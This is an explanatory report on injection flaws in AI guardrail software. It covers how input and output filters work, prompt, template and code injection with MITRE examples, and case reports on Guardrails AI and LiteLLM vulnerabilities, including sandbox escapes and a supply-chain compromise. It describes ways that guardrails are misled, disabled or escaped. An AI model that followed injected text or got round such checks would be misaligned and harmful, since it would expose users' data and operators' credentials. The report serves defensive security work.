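# Injection flaws in the guardrail code of AI systems

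## How guardrails work and where injection can enter

A guardrail is software that checks or changes what goes into or comes out of a large language model, an AI system that produces text in response to text. Companies put guardrails around chatbots, coding assistants and other products to block abusive requests, mask personal data or hold back replies that break their rules. Alignment, by contrast, means training the model itself to behave well. *How Good Are the LLM Guardrails on the Market?*, a comparison by Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, treats guardrails as an outside layer that a developer can update without changing the model.

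Guardrails are also software, with the usual bugs. Researchers have found some that let an outsider run commands on the guardrail's server, and others that caused the guardrail to give wrong results or not run at all. Many of these are injection flaws, in which a program treats text as an instruction when it should treat it as data. Where that can happen depends on what a message passes through on its way to the model and back.

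### The path of one request

Suppose a shop's website has an assistant that answers questions about orders, and a customer types "Where is my parcel?" The application first passes the message to an input filter, which lets it through, rewrites it (for example, to mask a card number) or rejects it. If the filter rejects the message, the customer gets a stock refusal and the model never receives the question.

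The application next assembles the prompt, the text that the model will work from. The customer's question is only a small part of the prompt, which also includes the developer's standing instructions, the earlier conversation and perhaps an order record from the shop's database. Developers usually assemble it with a template, a text with blanks that a program called a template engine fills in. The application then sends the finished prompt to the model, often over the internet to a provider such as OpenAI, with a secret key that identifies the account to bill. An output filter examines the answer before the customer reads it.

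Real products add more checkpoints. NeMo Guardrails is an open-source library from the chip company NVIDIA, which calls its guardrails "rails." NVIDIA's *Architecture Overview* lists five kinds in the order they run. Input rails inspect the user's message, retrieval rails filter documents that the application has looked up, and dialog rails steer the conversation. Execution rails then check each tool call's input and output, and output rails inspect the reply. Most applications use only some of these; according to NVIDIA's *Guardrail Types*, input and output rails are the most common.

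Some checks run alongside the model to save time. OpenAI's *Quickstart* for its guardrail library describes a "preflight" stage before the model call, an input stage in parallel with it, and an output stage afterwards. A parallel check can still withhold the model's answer, but it can't mask personal data in time because the model has already received the text.

A guardrail may be a library inside the application or a separate server in front of the model. *PLLuM* (2025) describes a family of Polish language models whose requests and replies all pass through a separate guardrail server. Larger organisations often place guardrails in an LLM gateway, a server that passes their requests to several model providers and holds the providers' keys. LiteLLM is one such gateway. In all of these arrangements, someone other than the AI laboratory tends to write the rules. For example, *Beyond Training*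 (2026), a survey of controls that apply while a model is in use, notes that OpenAI supplies the framework in its toolkit for building agents, and the application developer defines the checks.

### Forms of guardrail, and what each one reads

The simplest guardrail is a word list, a type of deny-list that refuses listed items and lets everything else through. A pattern match is a little more flexible because one pattern can cover many wordings of the same phrase.

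Red Hat's *Developing LLM guardrail configs locally with NeMo Guardrails* (2026) shows the limits of pattern matching. In it, Rob Geada built three versions of a filter meant to catch prompt injection. The first looked for a single phrase and was easy to evade. The second used about three dozen patterns. It caught the obvious attacks but missed all four subtler ones, and it blocked all four harmless questions that contained suspicious words, including one about turning off a webcam effect.

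Geada's third version used a classifier, a small model trained on labelled examples to sort text into categories. It judged 12 of 13 prompts correctly and took about 90 milliseconds for each on a laptop. This is only a demonstration, since there were just 13 prompts and most were chosen to expose the weaknesses of patterns, but it is plausible that classifiers do better than patterns. Many classifiers return a score, and the operator sets the threshold. The filter in *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026) has two thresholds. It rejects a message that scores above the upper one. If the score falls between them, the model answers and the filter then examines the answer.

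Older moderation classifiers have a fixed set of labels, so a company can't adapt them to an unusual policy by describing it. *Taxonomy-Adaptive Moderation Model with Robust Guardrails for Large Language Models* (2025) gives this lack of adaptability as their main limit. A model-based filter avoids it by prompting a language model to judge whether a text is acceptable. In the version that NVIDIA's *LLM Self-Check* documents, the developer writes the rules in plain English and leaves a slot for the user's message. The library inserts the message and prompts the model for a yes or no answer on whether to block it. According to NVIDIA's *Prompt Configuration*, these prompts are templates for Jinja2, a common Python template engine. The customer's question about a parcel therefore goes through prompt assembly twice, once for the filter and once for the assistant.

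Guardrails can also run custom code. Cloudera's *Custom Guardrail* offers developers "arbitrary Python code" for anything its content filters and model-based filter cannot cover, such as a business rule or a call to an outside service. PLLuM's guardrail server likewise accepts any Python function as a check. According to LiteLLM's *Custom Code Guardrail*, an administrator can write the function as text in the gateway's configuration.

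All of these forms read untrusted text by design, but they also read other inputs that are easier to overlook. A configuration file sets which patterns the guardrail matches, which prompt it sends or which model it loads. In some products it also names program code to run. For example, an entry in LiteLLM's *Custom Guardrail* points to a Python file and the class to load from it. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025) notes that the open-source framework Guardrails AI has used its own dialect of XML, a text format for structured data, to describe checks. The framework's public hub offers hundreds of ready-made checks. Geada's classifier was also downloaded, when the first message to reach the filter caused it to fetch roughly 750 megabytes from Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models. An attacker who can change a configuration file or publish an add-on package may be able to attack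 the guardrail without sending the chatbot a message.

### Code, template and prompt injection

Code injection is a flaw that lets text supplied as data run as program code. The lazy way to build a calculator web page, for example, is to pass whatever the visitor types to the programming language's own function for evaluating expressions. If the visitor types 2 + 3, the page shows 5. But the function accepts the whole language, not only sums, so the visitor can run anything the server could run. A careful programmer would accept only digits and arithmetic signs.

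A template normally contains a blank for, say, a customer's name, and the template engine inserts the name as plain text. Template injection becomes possible when a program instead pastes the customer's text into the template itself before the engine processes it. Most engines have a small expression language, so they will evaluate any expression in that text. *CWE-1336*, an entry in a public list of software weaknesses maintained by the non-profit organisation MITRE, describes a harmless test, which is to enter an expression for seven times seven and see whether the page returns 49. MITRE classifies template injection as code injection because expressions in many engines can do much more than arithmetic. It recommends running the engine in a sandbox, a restricted environment meant to stop code from reaching the rest of the machine.

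In prompt injection, a language model, rather than an interpreter or engine, follows text as an instruction when it was meant to examine it. MITRE's *CWE-1427* gives the example of a program that asks a model to explain the difference between two entries in the weakness list. The user is supposed to type two entry numbers, but after the second number one user adds a request for a poem about parrots in the style of a pirate, and the model writes one. The model receives the instructions and the data as one text, and MITRE notes that the model often has no way to tell them apart.

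MITRE suggests fixing the parrot problem by checking that each input is an entry number. This works because valid inputs have a narrow form. A guardrail can't use such a check because it must accept any text that anybody might send. MITRE also reasonably recommends guardrails as one defence against prompt injection, but a model-based filter builds its own prompt out of untrusted text, so it can have the same weakness.

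The harm from prompt injection depends on what the model can operate. An injected prompt may only make the model write a silly poem. But MITRE warns that if the application passes the model's output to a code interpreter, the result can be remote code execution, in which an attacker runs commands of their choice on someone else's machine over a network.

Published sources use the terms "template injection" and "prompt injection" inconsistently. MITRE lists a flaw in a language-model library as an example of template injection but describes it as "one variant of a 'prompt injection' attack." A flaw's mechanism is a better guide to the fix than its name. If a template engine evaluated the text, the fix belongs in the code that calls the engine, and training the model will not help.

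### Misled, not running, or a way in

People say that an attacker "bypassed" a guardrail when any of three quite different things has happened.

The filter may have been running normally and given the wrong verdict. Unit 42 measured this on three unnamed commercial platforms, with every filter at its strictest setting. It sent 123 malicious prompts that had all worked as attacks in earlier research. The input filters stopped 65 of them on one platform, 112 on another and 114 on the third. The platform that caught the most also blocked 131 of 1,000 harmless prompts, 95 of them questions about mathematics. Unit 42 finished these tests before 10 March 2025, so the exact rates are a poor guide to today's products. But the trade-off between blocking harmful prompts and letting harmless ones through still appeared in the November 2026 tests in *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail*. The filter blocked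 517 prompts from a collection of harmful requests, but it also blocked 24 harmless prompts from another test set. The model behind the filter refused only three more from that second set.

If an attacker tricks a filter into passing bad text, the damage is limited because the text then goes to the model, which may well refuse it, as the models in Unit 42's tests often did.

The check may also not have run at all. Every guardrail needs a rule for what happens when it breaks. It can fail open, which lets requests through, or fail closed, which blocks them. OpenAI's library fails open by default. If a check cannot run, for instance because the configuration names a nonexistent model, the library reports that nothing was wrong and the request continues. Developers must turn on a strict mode to get an error instead. Confusingly, the documentation calls the default "fail-safe". NVIDIA made the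 opposite choice for its model-based filter of user messages, which by default treats an empty answer from the model as unsafe and blocks the message. Failing closed can take the whole product down when the guardrail breaks, but failing open lets attackers get past the guardrail if they can break it.

A guardrail can be listed in a configuration file and still block nothing, even when its code works correctly. LiteLLM's *Guardrails* documents a mode that records verdicts without blocking anything. It also documents a setting that makes a check run on every request; without it, a check may run only on requests that specify it. Both options have legitimate uses, and neither is a flaw.

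In the remaining case, which is the most serious, an attacker uses the filter to break into the server. The attacker tries to make the guardrail's own code do something while it handles text or loads its configuration, rather than to get forbidden text past it. The guardrail could correctly block a message and still have run the attacker's commands while examining it. Code injection and template injection make this possible. Prompt injection against a model-based filter normally produces only a wrong answer, unless the surrounding program does something riskier with the model's output than check it for a yes or a no.

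These failures need different fixes. Better training data can make a filter harder to mislead, but it doesn't help if the filter is switched off. Even a highly accurate classifier can be part of a program that lets an attacker take control of the server.

### Why a guardrail is worth attacking

A guardrail receives every message it is meant to check, including sensitive ones. A filter that masks card numbers, for example, has to read them first. A guardrail also handles hostile text by design, before anything else has cleaned it.

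NVIDIA's *Security Guidelines for LLM Integrations* advises developers to keep passwords and keys out of the language model's reach, in the service that makes the external call. In a gateway, the guardrail often runs in that same service. A LiteLLM configuration file, for example, lists guardrails alongside model providers and pointers to their keys, and the gateway runs some custom checks on a thread in its own process. A sandbox is supposed to isolate the code for those checks from the rest of the gateway. If the sandbox fails, the attacker's code shares a process with credentials for every provider the organisation uses, and can potentially read other people's conversations as they pass through the gateway.

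An application's exposure depends heavily on where its guardrail code runs and what that code can do. An application that sends text to a remote moderation service and gets back scores runs very little guardrail code of its own, and a bug in that service would affect the service's operator first. The more a guardrail can do locally, such as load packages, fill templates or run custom functions, the more an attacker gains by taking it over.

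### How flaws get numbers and scores

When somebody finds a flaw in software, the maintainers usually publish an advisory, a public notice that describes the flaw, the affected versions and the fix. The flaw may also get an entry in CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), the public catalogue of software flaws. According to the CVE Program's *About CVE Records*, an entry consists of a number, a brief description and references to reports and advisories. The number, such as CVE-2023-7063, contains the year and lets people be sure they mean the same flaw.

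The examples above come from MITRE's Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), which lists types of weakness rather than individual flaws. Code injection is CWE-94, template injection is CWE-1336, and prompt injection is CWE-1427. MITRE added the prompt injection entry in November 2024, so a search for CWE-1427 can miss older cases filed under other entries.

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates the severity of a flaw from 0 to 10. Version 3.1 has eight base metrics. Four describe what an attack requires: whether the attacker can work over a network or must be nearby, how difficult the attack is, what privileges it needs, and whether a user has to do something first. A fifth covers whether the damage spreads beyond the vulnerable component, and the last three rate the harm to confidentiality, integrity and availability. A score of 9.0 or more is critical, and 7.0 to 8.9 is high.

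The scoring formula is fixed, but people choose its inputs, and their choices differ. By mid-2025, 458 organisations could issue CVE numbers and attach scores, and the largest group was vendors that handle flaws in their own products. The US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD) has long added its own scores. In *The Cathedral and the Bazaar of Software Vulnerabilities*, Zhang, Massacci and Zhang (2026) compared 44,180 flaws scored by both the issuing organisation and the NVD. For 194 of the 266 issuing organisations (73%), the typical entry differed from the NVD's on at least one metric. For CVE-2023-7063, the two assessments differed only on whether a user had to take part in the attack, but that was enough to change the severity level. Zhang and colleagues also found that one issuer gave different ratings to flaws with identical descriptions.

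Scorers can easily disagree about the privileges metric for guardrail flaws. Suppose only an administrator can add a custom check, and that feature has a code injection flaw. A scorer who assumes that administrator access is restricted will rate the flaw lower than one who has noticed that many installations let anybody act as administrator.

Submissions to the NVD grew by 263% between 2020 and 2025. In response, NIST, the US standards agency that runs the database, announced in April 2026 that it would no longer routinely compute its own score for a flaw already scored by the organisation that submitted it (NIST, 2026). For a recent guardrail flaw, the only published score may therefore be the vendor's.

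## Case reports: code execution in the Guardrails AI framework

Guardrails AI is an open-source Python framework, maintained by a company of the same name, that checks a language model's output. Two flaws in the framework became public in 2024 and a third in May 2026, in the same week that an attacker published a malicious release of the framework. In every case, the hostile input was a file or package that a developer loaded or installed. None of the advisories describes an attack through a chat message.

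### Validators, RAIL files and the Hub

The framework's basic unit is the validator, a piece of Python that tests a text against one rule. According to Guardrails AI's *Validators*, the developer also chooses what happens when a text fails. The framework can prompt the model again, repair the text, drop the invalid value, raise an error or just log the failure. For example, a validator called Two Words passes only texts of exactly two words, and its repair keeps only the first two words.

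Developers can select validators in Python code or list them in a file written in RAIL ("Reliable AI markup Language"), the framework's XML dialect. According to Guardrails AI's *Use Guardrails via RAIL*, one part of the file lists the fields the model's answer must contain, with each field's type and validators, and the other part contains the prompt. In the manual's example, a bank wants a list of its fees from a document. Each fee's name must be in lower case and two words long, and if it isn't two words long, the framework asks the model again. By default, the framework raises no error for a check it doesn't support and leaves that field unchecked, so a misspelt rule is easy to miss.

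The company chose XML for RAIL files partly because anyone who knows HTML would find it familiar, and partly so that programs in any language could enforce the same file. As a result, a developer who opens a RAIL file sees what looks like a form, with rules for an answer and instructions to a model, and has little reason to think of it as a program.

With version 0.4.0, Guardrails AI opened the Guardrails Hub, a free marketplace for validators, to keep the core package small. Developers installed validators from it with a single command. Outsiders could submit simple validators from the command line or register more complex ones through a Google form. The catalogue in Guardrails AI's *The Guardrails Hub* listed 65 validators in late November 2026, though some descriptions of the Hub mention hundreds. They include checks for toxic language, leaked passwords, and negative statements about a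 company called Sky Electric. NVIDIA's *GuardrailsAI Integration* explains how to load Hub validators into NeMo Guardrails, so the Hub also reached people who didn't use the Guardrails AI framework itself.

### CVE-2024-6961: a RAIL file that could read other files

XML lets an author define abbreviations, called entities, which the parser (the program that reads the file) replaces with longer text. A contract might define a short name for a company's full legal title and use it throughout. An entity can also be external, which means the parser gets the longer text by opening a separate file and copying in its contents. A long manual might use external entities to include chapters stored in separate files. External entities are dangerous when a stranger wrote the XML, because the stranger chooses which file the parser opens.

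Natan Nehorai of the security company JFrog found that Guardrails AI expanded external entities in RAIL files. JFrog's *JFSA-2024-001035519* (2024) demonstrates how the contents of a private file on the developer's machine could end up in the RAIL file's prompt, go to the model provider and come back in the model's reply. An attacker could read files this way but not run commands.

The attack requires someone to run a RAIL file from an outside source. The attacker also needs to see the reply, as they could if a service ran RAIL files for its customers and returned the results. If a developer ran a malicious file on a laptop, the private contents would still go to the model provider but would not necessarily reach the attacker. These conditions probably explain why JFrog rated the flaw's severity as only medium.

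Miggo, another security company, traced the flaw to two places where the code created an XML parser without disabling external entities. This looks like an oversight, because RAIL has its own placeholders for inserting a document into a prompt and had no obvious need for external entities. The fix disabled them in both places. GitLab's advisory *CVE-2024-6961* (2024) lists every version before 0.5.0 as affected.

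### CVE-2024-45858: validator arguments run as Python

Many validators need arguments, such as the minimum and maximum for a length check or the list of options for a check of valid choices. In a RAIL file, the developer writes these arguments after the validator's name. RAIL files are XML, so the arguments are text, but the validator's Python code may require a number or a list.

Guardrails AI solved this by passing the text between an argument's curly braces to eval, Python's built-in function for evaluating expressions. As with the calculator web page, the framework would therefore run arbitrary code contained in a RAIL file.

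This was a deliberate feature, unlike the external entities. HiddenLayer's *Eval on XML parameters allows arbitrary code execution when loading RAIL file* (2024) reprints the function, in which a comment describes an argument in braces as "a Python expression". The approach is appealing because one line of code handles numbers, lists and every other kind of value. If an expression failed to evaluate, the developer got a message that it was not valid, but the function's author had evidently not considered valid expressions that did harm.

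Leo Ring, an intern at the AI security company HiddenLayer, found the flaw. An attacker had to write a hostile RAIL file and get a developer to load it. HiddenLayer suggests that the developer might find the file recommended on a forum or in a public code repository. Loading the file was enough to run the attacker's code, because the framework evaluated the arguments while reading the file, before any model had produced an answer to check. The code had the same access as the program that loaded the file. For an application that calls a commercial model, this usually includes the key to its account with the model provider.

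The public notices list different affected versions. HiddenLayer gives 0.2.9 to 0.5.0. NVD's *CVE-2024-45858 Detail* (2024) gives 0.2.9 "up to 0.5.10", which leaves it unclear whether 0.5.10 is safe. HiddenLayer's timeline lists 0.5.10 as the version with the fix, so it is. OSV's *CVE-2024-45858* (2024), an entry in a database of flaws in open-source software, lists 0.5.1 to 0.5.9 as affected, and GitLab's *CVE-2024-45858* (2024) gives the same range. HiddenLayer's narrower range may date from July 2024, when it first contacted the company. Anyone running version 0.5.6 who relied on that range would have wrongly concluded that they were safe.

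Mohiuddin (2024) had invited reports of flaws that February in *Guardrails AI's Commitment to Responsible Vulnerability Disclosure*. The fix came about ten weeks after HiddenLayer's first message. The advisories name the fixed version, and GitLab links to the code change, but none describes how the new code reads arguments. The usual repair is a parser that accepts plain values, such as numbers and lists, and rejects anything that would have to run as code.

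A developer who upgraded to 0.5.0 in July 2024 to stop RAIL files from leaking data was still exposed to the other RAIL flaw, which let a RAIL file execute code.

### CVE-2026-31233: a script that runs at installation

The third flaw was in the command that installed validators from the Hub. Each validator had a manifest, a short file that described the package and could name a script to run after installation. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-31233 Detail* (2026), the framework built the script's path from the manifest and ran the script without any check. Anyone who could publish on the Hub could therefore run code on the machine of anyone who installed their validator.

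Such a script had a legitimate purpose, since some validators depend on a machine-learning model as well as Python code, and the install command could download the model at the same time. Validators have different requirements, so it was convenient for each to include its own setup script.

How much this flaw gave an attacker is debatable, because a validator is itself Python code that people install in order to run. A hostile publisher could have put the same commands in the validator and waited for somebody to use it. The setup script mostly let the attack happen earlier, during installation, before a careful developer could read the downloaded code. That is a real weakness, but the rating of 9.8 out of 10 in GitLab's *CVE-2026-31233* (2026) seems too high. The rating is for an attack that needs no action by the victim, but according to the description on the same page, the victim must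 install a malicious package.

No advisory lists a fixed version. GitLab's page listed "no solution available yet" in June 2026, and OpenCVE (2026), a site that tracks CVE entries, listed no fix or workaround from the vendor. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-347* (2026), last modified on 1 July, gives 0.6.7 as the last affected version, although the framework had reached 0.10.0 by May. None of these entries shows whether the versions in between behave differently or had simply not been tested, so it would be unwise to assume that 0.7 or later is safe.

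There is also no sign that the project disputes the flaw. The CVE catalogue can mark an entry as disputed, and the NVD's page for this one has no such mark, though that doesn't mean the company accepts the report.

Guardrails AI retired the whole mechanism. *Migrating to 0.11.0* announced that the Hub's install command and private registry would permanently stop working on 6 August 2026. Validators are now ordinary packages on the Python Package Index (PyPI), the public site from which most Python developers install libraries, under names such as guardrails-ai-valid-url. The guide doesn't mention CVE-2026-31233, so the company may have had other reasons for the change. But without a registry the old command has no manifests to fetch, which should prevent this attack even for people on old versions.

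Developers still have to trust whoever publishes a validator, because a PyPI package can also contain hostile code, as the Guardrails AI package did in May 2026.

### CVE-2026-45758: the malicious release of May 2026

At about 6 p.m. Pacific time on 11 May 2026, an attacker published version 0.10.1 of the framework on PyPI, without needing a bug in the framework's code. Gurucul's *Malicious Payload Delivery Discovered in Guardrails-AI PyPI Package* relays the project's account of the attack. Somebody had stolen an employee's GitHub access token, which let its holder act as that employee. The attacker used it to start automated jobs in several of the company's repositories. These jobs exposed the secrets that the company used to publish its software, so the attacker could upload a release under the project's name.

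Gurucul, a security company, compared the release with version 0.10.0 and found about 15 extra lines in a single file. On Linux, those lines downloaded and ran another program whenever an application imported the library. In OSV's *MAL-2026-3607* (2026), Google's open-source security team attributed the release to a group called TeamPCP and a worm (a self-spreading program) called Mini Shai-Hulud. The worm stole credentials and used them to insert itself into every other package it could reach.

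Guardrails AI was one of many victims. The Hacker News' *Mini Shai-Hulud Worm Compromises TanStack, Mistral AI, Guardrails AI & More Packages* (2026) also lists packages from UiPath and OpenSearch. Most of the affected packages have nothing to do with AI safety, so there is little reason to think the attackers were targeting guardrails in particular.

Outside researchers discovered the malicious release within about two hours of publication, according to the maintainers' advisory, which OSV's *GHSA-xmpw-2vmm-p4p6* (2026) reproduces. This is consistent with SafeDep's running account, *Mass Supply Chain Attack Hits TanStack, Mistral AI npm and PyPI Packages* (2026), which added the release at about 03:05 UTC on 12 May, or 8:05 p.m. Pacific on 11 May. PyPI then quarantined the project. PyPI's *Project Quarantine* (2024) describes this as a way for administrators to mark a project as potentially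 harmful and make it hard to install. The quarantine also affected the clean versions, so the maintainers told users to install 0.10.0 directly from GitHub in the meantime.

The advisory describes the people at risk as those who installed 0.10.1 on 11 May. But 6 p.m. Pacific on 11 May was 1 a.m. on 12 May in UTC, so a developer in Europe or Asia who looked only for installations on the 11th would have missed the malicious one.

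The maintainers reported that the malicious version had sent no requests to the company's servers. They also found no evidence in their system and access logs that anyone had taken user data through their systems. These findings are reassuring about the company's own services, but the worm stole credentials from the machines on which it ran, and the company's logs would not necessarily show that. The advisory therefore told anyone who had installed 0.10.1 to treat the machine as potentially compromised, replace every credential accessible from it and check their GitHub account for unfamiliar repositories or automated jobs. The company also cancelled every user's key for the Hub on 13 May.

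At first the only remedy was to go back to 0.10.0. By 5 June there was also a clean 0.10.2, according to the NVD. MITRE's *Malicious code in guardrails-ai 0.10.1 (supply chain compromise)* (2026) classifies the case as embedded malicious code (CWE-506) rather than code injection. The distinction matters for prevention because a review of the framework's source code could have found the eval call or the unchecked setup script, but not the 15 lines, which were never part of the code the project's developers wrote.

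The CVE entry for the Hub flaw appeared on 12 May, the day after the malicious release. The timing was probably a coincidence, since somebody had reserved the CVE number on 9 March. The two notices were still confusing to read together, because the one for the Hub flaw covered versions up to 0.6.7 and listed no fix, while the one for the malicious release covered only 0.10.1 and the remedy was to go back one version.

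### Trust in files that describe safety rules

In all four cases, the framework or its users trusted something because of its role. The RAIL parser handled a rules file as if the developer had written it, and the Hub's installer handled a manifest as if its publisher were honest. People who installed 0.10.1 reasonably believed it came from the company.

The three coding flaws are arguably not very alarming, because each needs a victim to load or install something hostile, and developers who run strangers' files can come to harm in many other ways. There is also no public evidence that anyone exploited these flaws. GCVE (2024), a European vulnerability database, reproduces an assessment of CVE-2024-45858 by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, which records a proof of concept but no attacks. GCVE shows the same for CVE-2024-6961, and OpenCVE shows that CVE-2026-31233 is not in CISA's catalogue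 of exploited flaws. These fields are weak evidence, however, because CISA entered "none" under exploitation for the malicious version 0.10.1, which was itself an attack.

The objection is strongest for the Hub flaw, since installing a validator always meant trusting its author's code. It is weaker for RAIL files, because a developer who would never run a stranger's program might well copy a stranger's list of output rules, particularly when the manual compares the format to HTML.

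The objection also assumes that a careful developer can tell which sources are malicious. The people who installed 0.10.1 got the official package from the official site, but for about two hours that package was malicious because someone had stolen the means to publish it. The same could happen to the author of a popular validator. While the Hub's install command still worked, someone who stole that author's publishing rights could have used the setup script to attack even careful developers.

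## Case reports: custom-code guardrails in the LiteLLM gateway

Two flaws in LiteLLM, the open-source gateway, endangered a server that a whole organisation might share, whereas the flaws in Guardrails AI endangered whoever loaded a hostile file or package. Both LiteLLM flaws were in a feature that lets administrators write guardrails as Python code. The developers intended to confine that code to a sandbox, but the sandbox was weak in one place and effectively missing in another.

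### A guardrail written as a Python function

Applications send requests to the LiteLLM gateway in a single format, and the gateway translates them for any of more than 100 model providers. *Breaking LiteLLM*, a report by the security company Obsidian Security, describes the gateway's access controls. Users create virtual keys, which only the gateway accepts, instead of receiving the providers' keys. Each user also has a role. An ordinary user can call models and manage their own virtual keys. A proxy administrator, or anyone who holds the master key, controls the whole gateway.

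LiteLLM's custom-code feature lets an administrator write a short Python function that the gateway calls on requests, replies or both. The function receives the text, any images or tool calls, the name of the model, and the identity of the user and their team. A company could, for example, allow only its engineers to send program code to a model. The function returns one of four verdicts: allow the message, block it, change it, or let it through and record a violation.

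A five-line example in LiteLLM's manual blocks any message containing a number formatted like a US Social Security number. Other examples mask email addresses or reject replies that lack required fields.

According to the manual, this code runs in a restricted environment. It can't import Python's libraries or open files, and it can call only the helper functions that LiteLLM provides, for tasks such as matching patterns and contacting an outside moderation service. By default, the gateway now stops a function that runs for more than 30 seconds and refuses its requests to internal network addresses unless an administrator allows them.

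### CVE-2026-40217: a sandbox that checked the source text

An administrator can test a new guardrail on a sample message before putting it into use. The gateway has a separate endpoint (a server address for one particular job) that accepts the guardrail's code and the sample, runs the code on the sample and returns the verdict.

In X41 D-Sec's *Guardrail Sandbox Escape in LiteLLM*, Markus Vervier showed that code sent to this endpoint could escape the sandbox and run any command on the server. The security company STAR Labs independently found the same weakness while preparing for Pwn2Own Berlin, a hacking contest. STAR Labs' *Race Against The Patch* (2026) describes the home-made sandbox, which had two layers. The first checked the source text against a deny-list of patterns before the code ran. The second removed Python's built-in functions, such as the one that opens files, and left the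 code with only LiteLLM's helpers.

The deny-list failed because a Python program's source doesn't reliably show what the program will do. A program can construct names while it runs, so a forbidden word need not appear in the source. Python also lets a running program change its own compiled instructions, which a filter that read the source beforehand can't check.

Even without such tricks, the list would have had to be complete to work. Python gives programs access to many of its own internals, and there are often several ways to reach the same function. STAR Labs found that LiteLLM's list banned some of these routes but omitted others to the same functions. The developers could have added the missing names, but they would have had to keep finding more, and a new version of Python might introduce others.

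Such filters also reject harmless code. One that looks for the word "import" to catch import statements would reject a guardrail that screens messages for "import duty". Geada's pattern filter for prompts had the same problem.

The second layer failed for a different reason. The gateway removed the built-in functions from the submitted code, but not from the helper functions it gave that code. A Python function is an object that a program can inspect, and it keeps a link to the environment where it was defined. LiteLLM's helpers were defined in an ordinary part of the gateway's program, where the whole language was available, so submitted code could follow these links back to what the sandbox had removed.

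STAR Labs therefore calls the design unsound, which seems right. Removing the helpers would have left administrators with very little to write guardrails with, and might not have prevented an escape, because even numbers and strings are objects in Python. X41 D-Sec and STAR Labs also escaped in different ways. If the only problem had been one missing entry in the list, both teams would probably have found that entry.

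According to the vendor's advisory, reproduced in OSV's *GHSA-wxxx-gvqv-xp7p* (2026), reaching the endpoint requires administrator credentials in default configurations. An attacker with those credentials could run code with all of the gateway's permissions.

A Docker image packages a program with everything it needs and runs in a container, which separates it from the rest of the machine. LiteLLM's default image ran the gateway as root, the account with full rights, so an attacker could rewrite the gateway's program files and install other software in the container, as well as read the gateway's secrets. Root access inside a container doesn't automatically extend to the underlying machine, but it gives an attacker a good starting point for attacking that machine.

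X41 D-Sec recommended running the gateway under an ordinary account instead. This would have limited what an attacker could do afterwards but would not have protected the providers' keys, because the gateway needs those keys under any account and the attacker's code was running inside the gateway.

### The fix, and the version that contains it

BerriAI, the company that maintains LiteLLM, replaced the home-made sandbox with RestrictedPython, an open-source library for running a limited subset of Python. RestrictedPython parses the code into a description of the program's structure, rather than searching the source text for forbidden words, and rejects any construct that is not on its list of permitted ones. It also rewrites some permitted operations, such as looking up part of an object, so that a check runs whenever the program performs one. This check also applies when the program works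 out a forbidden name while running.

This is a much better design, but the code still runs in the gateway's process. A mistake in RestrictedPython, or in the helpers LiteLLM adds to it, could expose the same keys.

The first stable version with the fix is 1.83.10, from late April 2026, though sources disagree on the version number. The vendor's advisory text in the OSV record gives 1.83.11, but the same record lists 1.83.9 as the last affected version and 1.83.10 as the fixed one, as does GitLab's *CVE-2026-40217* (2026). The release notes, LiteLLM's *v1.83.10*, include the change to RestrictedPython, and the timeline in Obsidian Security's report places it in the same release.

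LiteLLM's changelog lists the change in an earlier nightly build (an automatic test release) numbered 1.83.9, though the advisory counts 1.83.9 as affected. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2601* (2026), another record of the flaw, still contained both 1.83.10 and 1.83.11 in July. The error is fairly harmless, since anyone who follows the text and installs 1.83.11 still gets the fix.

### CVE-2026-59821: live guardrails without the checks

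When an administrator saves a guardrail, the gateway starts using it on real traffic. The endpoints that create and update these live guardrails are separate from the test endpoint, which runs a guardrail's code once on a sample. Until version 1.82.0, the create and update endpoints did not apply the test endpoint's checks, according to the vendor's text in OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3478* (2026).

Obsidian Security's report explains that the live endpoints never compared the code with the deny-list. They ran it in an environment with a set of approved helpers, but Python adds all its built-in functions to such an environment unless the programmer explicitly replaces them, and LiteLLM's code did not. An attacker could therefore open files and run commands with ordinary Python code, without knowing how to escape a sandbox.

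Some of the code also ran as soon as the gateway saved the guardrail, before any message arrived. The guardrail could then run on every request it covered, so an attacker could use it to keep reading other people's conversations.

Obsidian Security treated this as a variant of CVE-2026-40217 and did not request a CVE number for it. The vendor's July 2026 advisory for CVE-2026-59821 describes the same mistake at the same endpoints, so the two are almost certainly the same flaw. The vendor uses "CVE-2026-40217" only for the test endpoint, whereas Obsidian Security's report uses it for both problems.

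Version 1.82.0 extended the checks to live guardrails. According to Red Hat's *CVE-2026-59821*, the create and update endpoints received the same code-safety checks as the test endpoint. X41 D-Sec had already defeated those checks. GitLab's *CVE-2026-59821* (2026) lists every version before 1.82.0 as affected by the missing checks. The weak sandbox remained until 1.83.10, so live guardrails relied on it between those two releases.

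| Version | Code sent for testing | Code saved as a live guardrail |
|---|---|---|
| 1.81.8 to 1.81.16 | Home-made sandbox | No effective restriction |
| 1.82.0 to 1.83.9 | Home-made sandbox | The same home-made sandbox |
| 1.83.10 onwards | RestrictedPython | RestrictedPython |

The middle row is partly an inference, because the advisory for CVE-2026-40217 names only the test endpoint, and X41 D-Sec and STAR Labs both demonstrated their escapes there. The evidence for it is still good. SentinelOne's *CVE-2026-59821* describes the change in 1.82.0 as a single validator with one list of forbidden patterns, which both kinds of endpoint had to use. Obsidian Security's timeline also notes that attackers could still get past the deny-list after this first patch.

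The advisory for CVE-2026-40217 suggests that people who can't upgrade block access to the test endpoint. If the inference above is right, doing so on versions 1.82.0 to 1.83.9 would have left the endpoints for live guardrails open, and those run code in the same weak sandbox. The advisory for CVE-2026-59821 recommends version 1.82.0 or later, but upgrading only to 1.82.0 would have fixed that flaw and left CVE-2026-40217 in place.

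### Does it matter if only administrators can do it?

In both reports, an attacker needs administrator rights to exploit the flaw. This may make the flaw seem less important, since organisations trust their administrators, who can already change every setting on the gateway.

LiteLLM's design supports this view, because an administrator can run code on the server without escaping from a guardrail. The gateway can connect AI systems to tools through a standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP), and an administrator can register a tool server that the gateway then starts as a program on its own machine. STAR Labs quotes a source code comment that describes the resulting ability to run arbitrary code as an "accepted residual risk", because only administrators have access. Obsidian Security could still run commands this way on version 1.88.0, well after both guardrail fixes, and considers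 it a trade-off rather than a bug.

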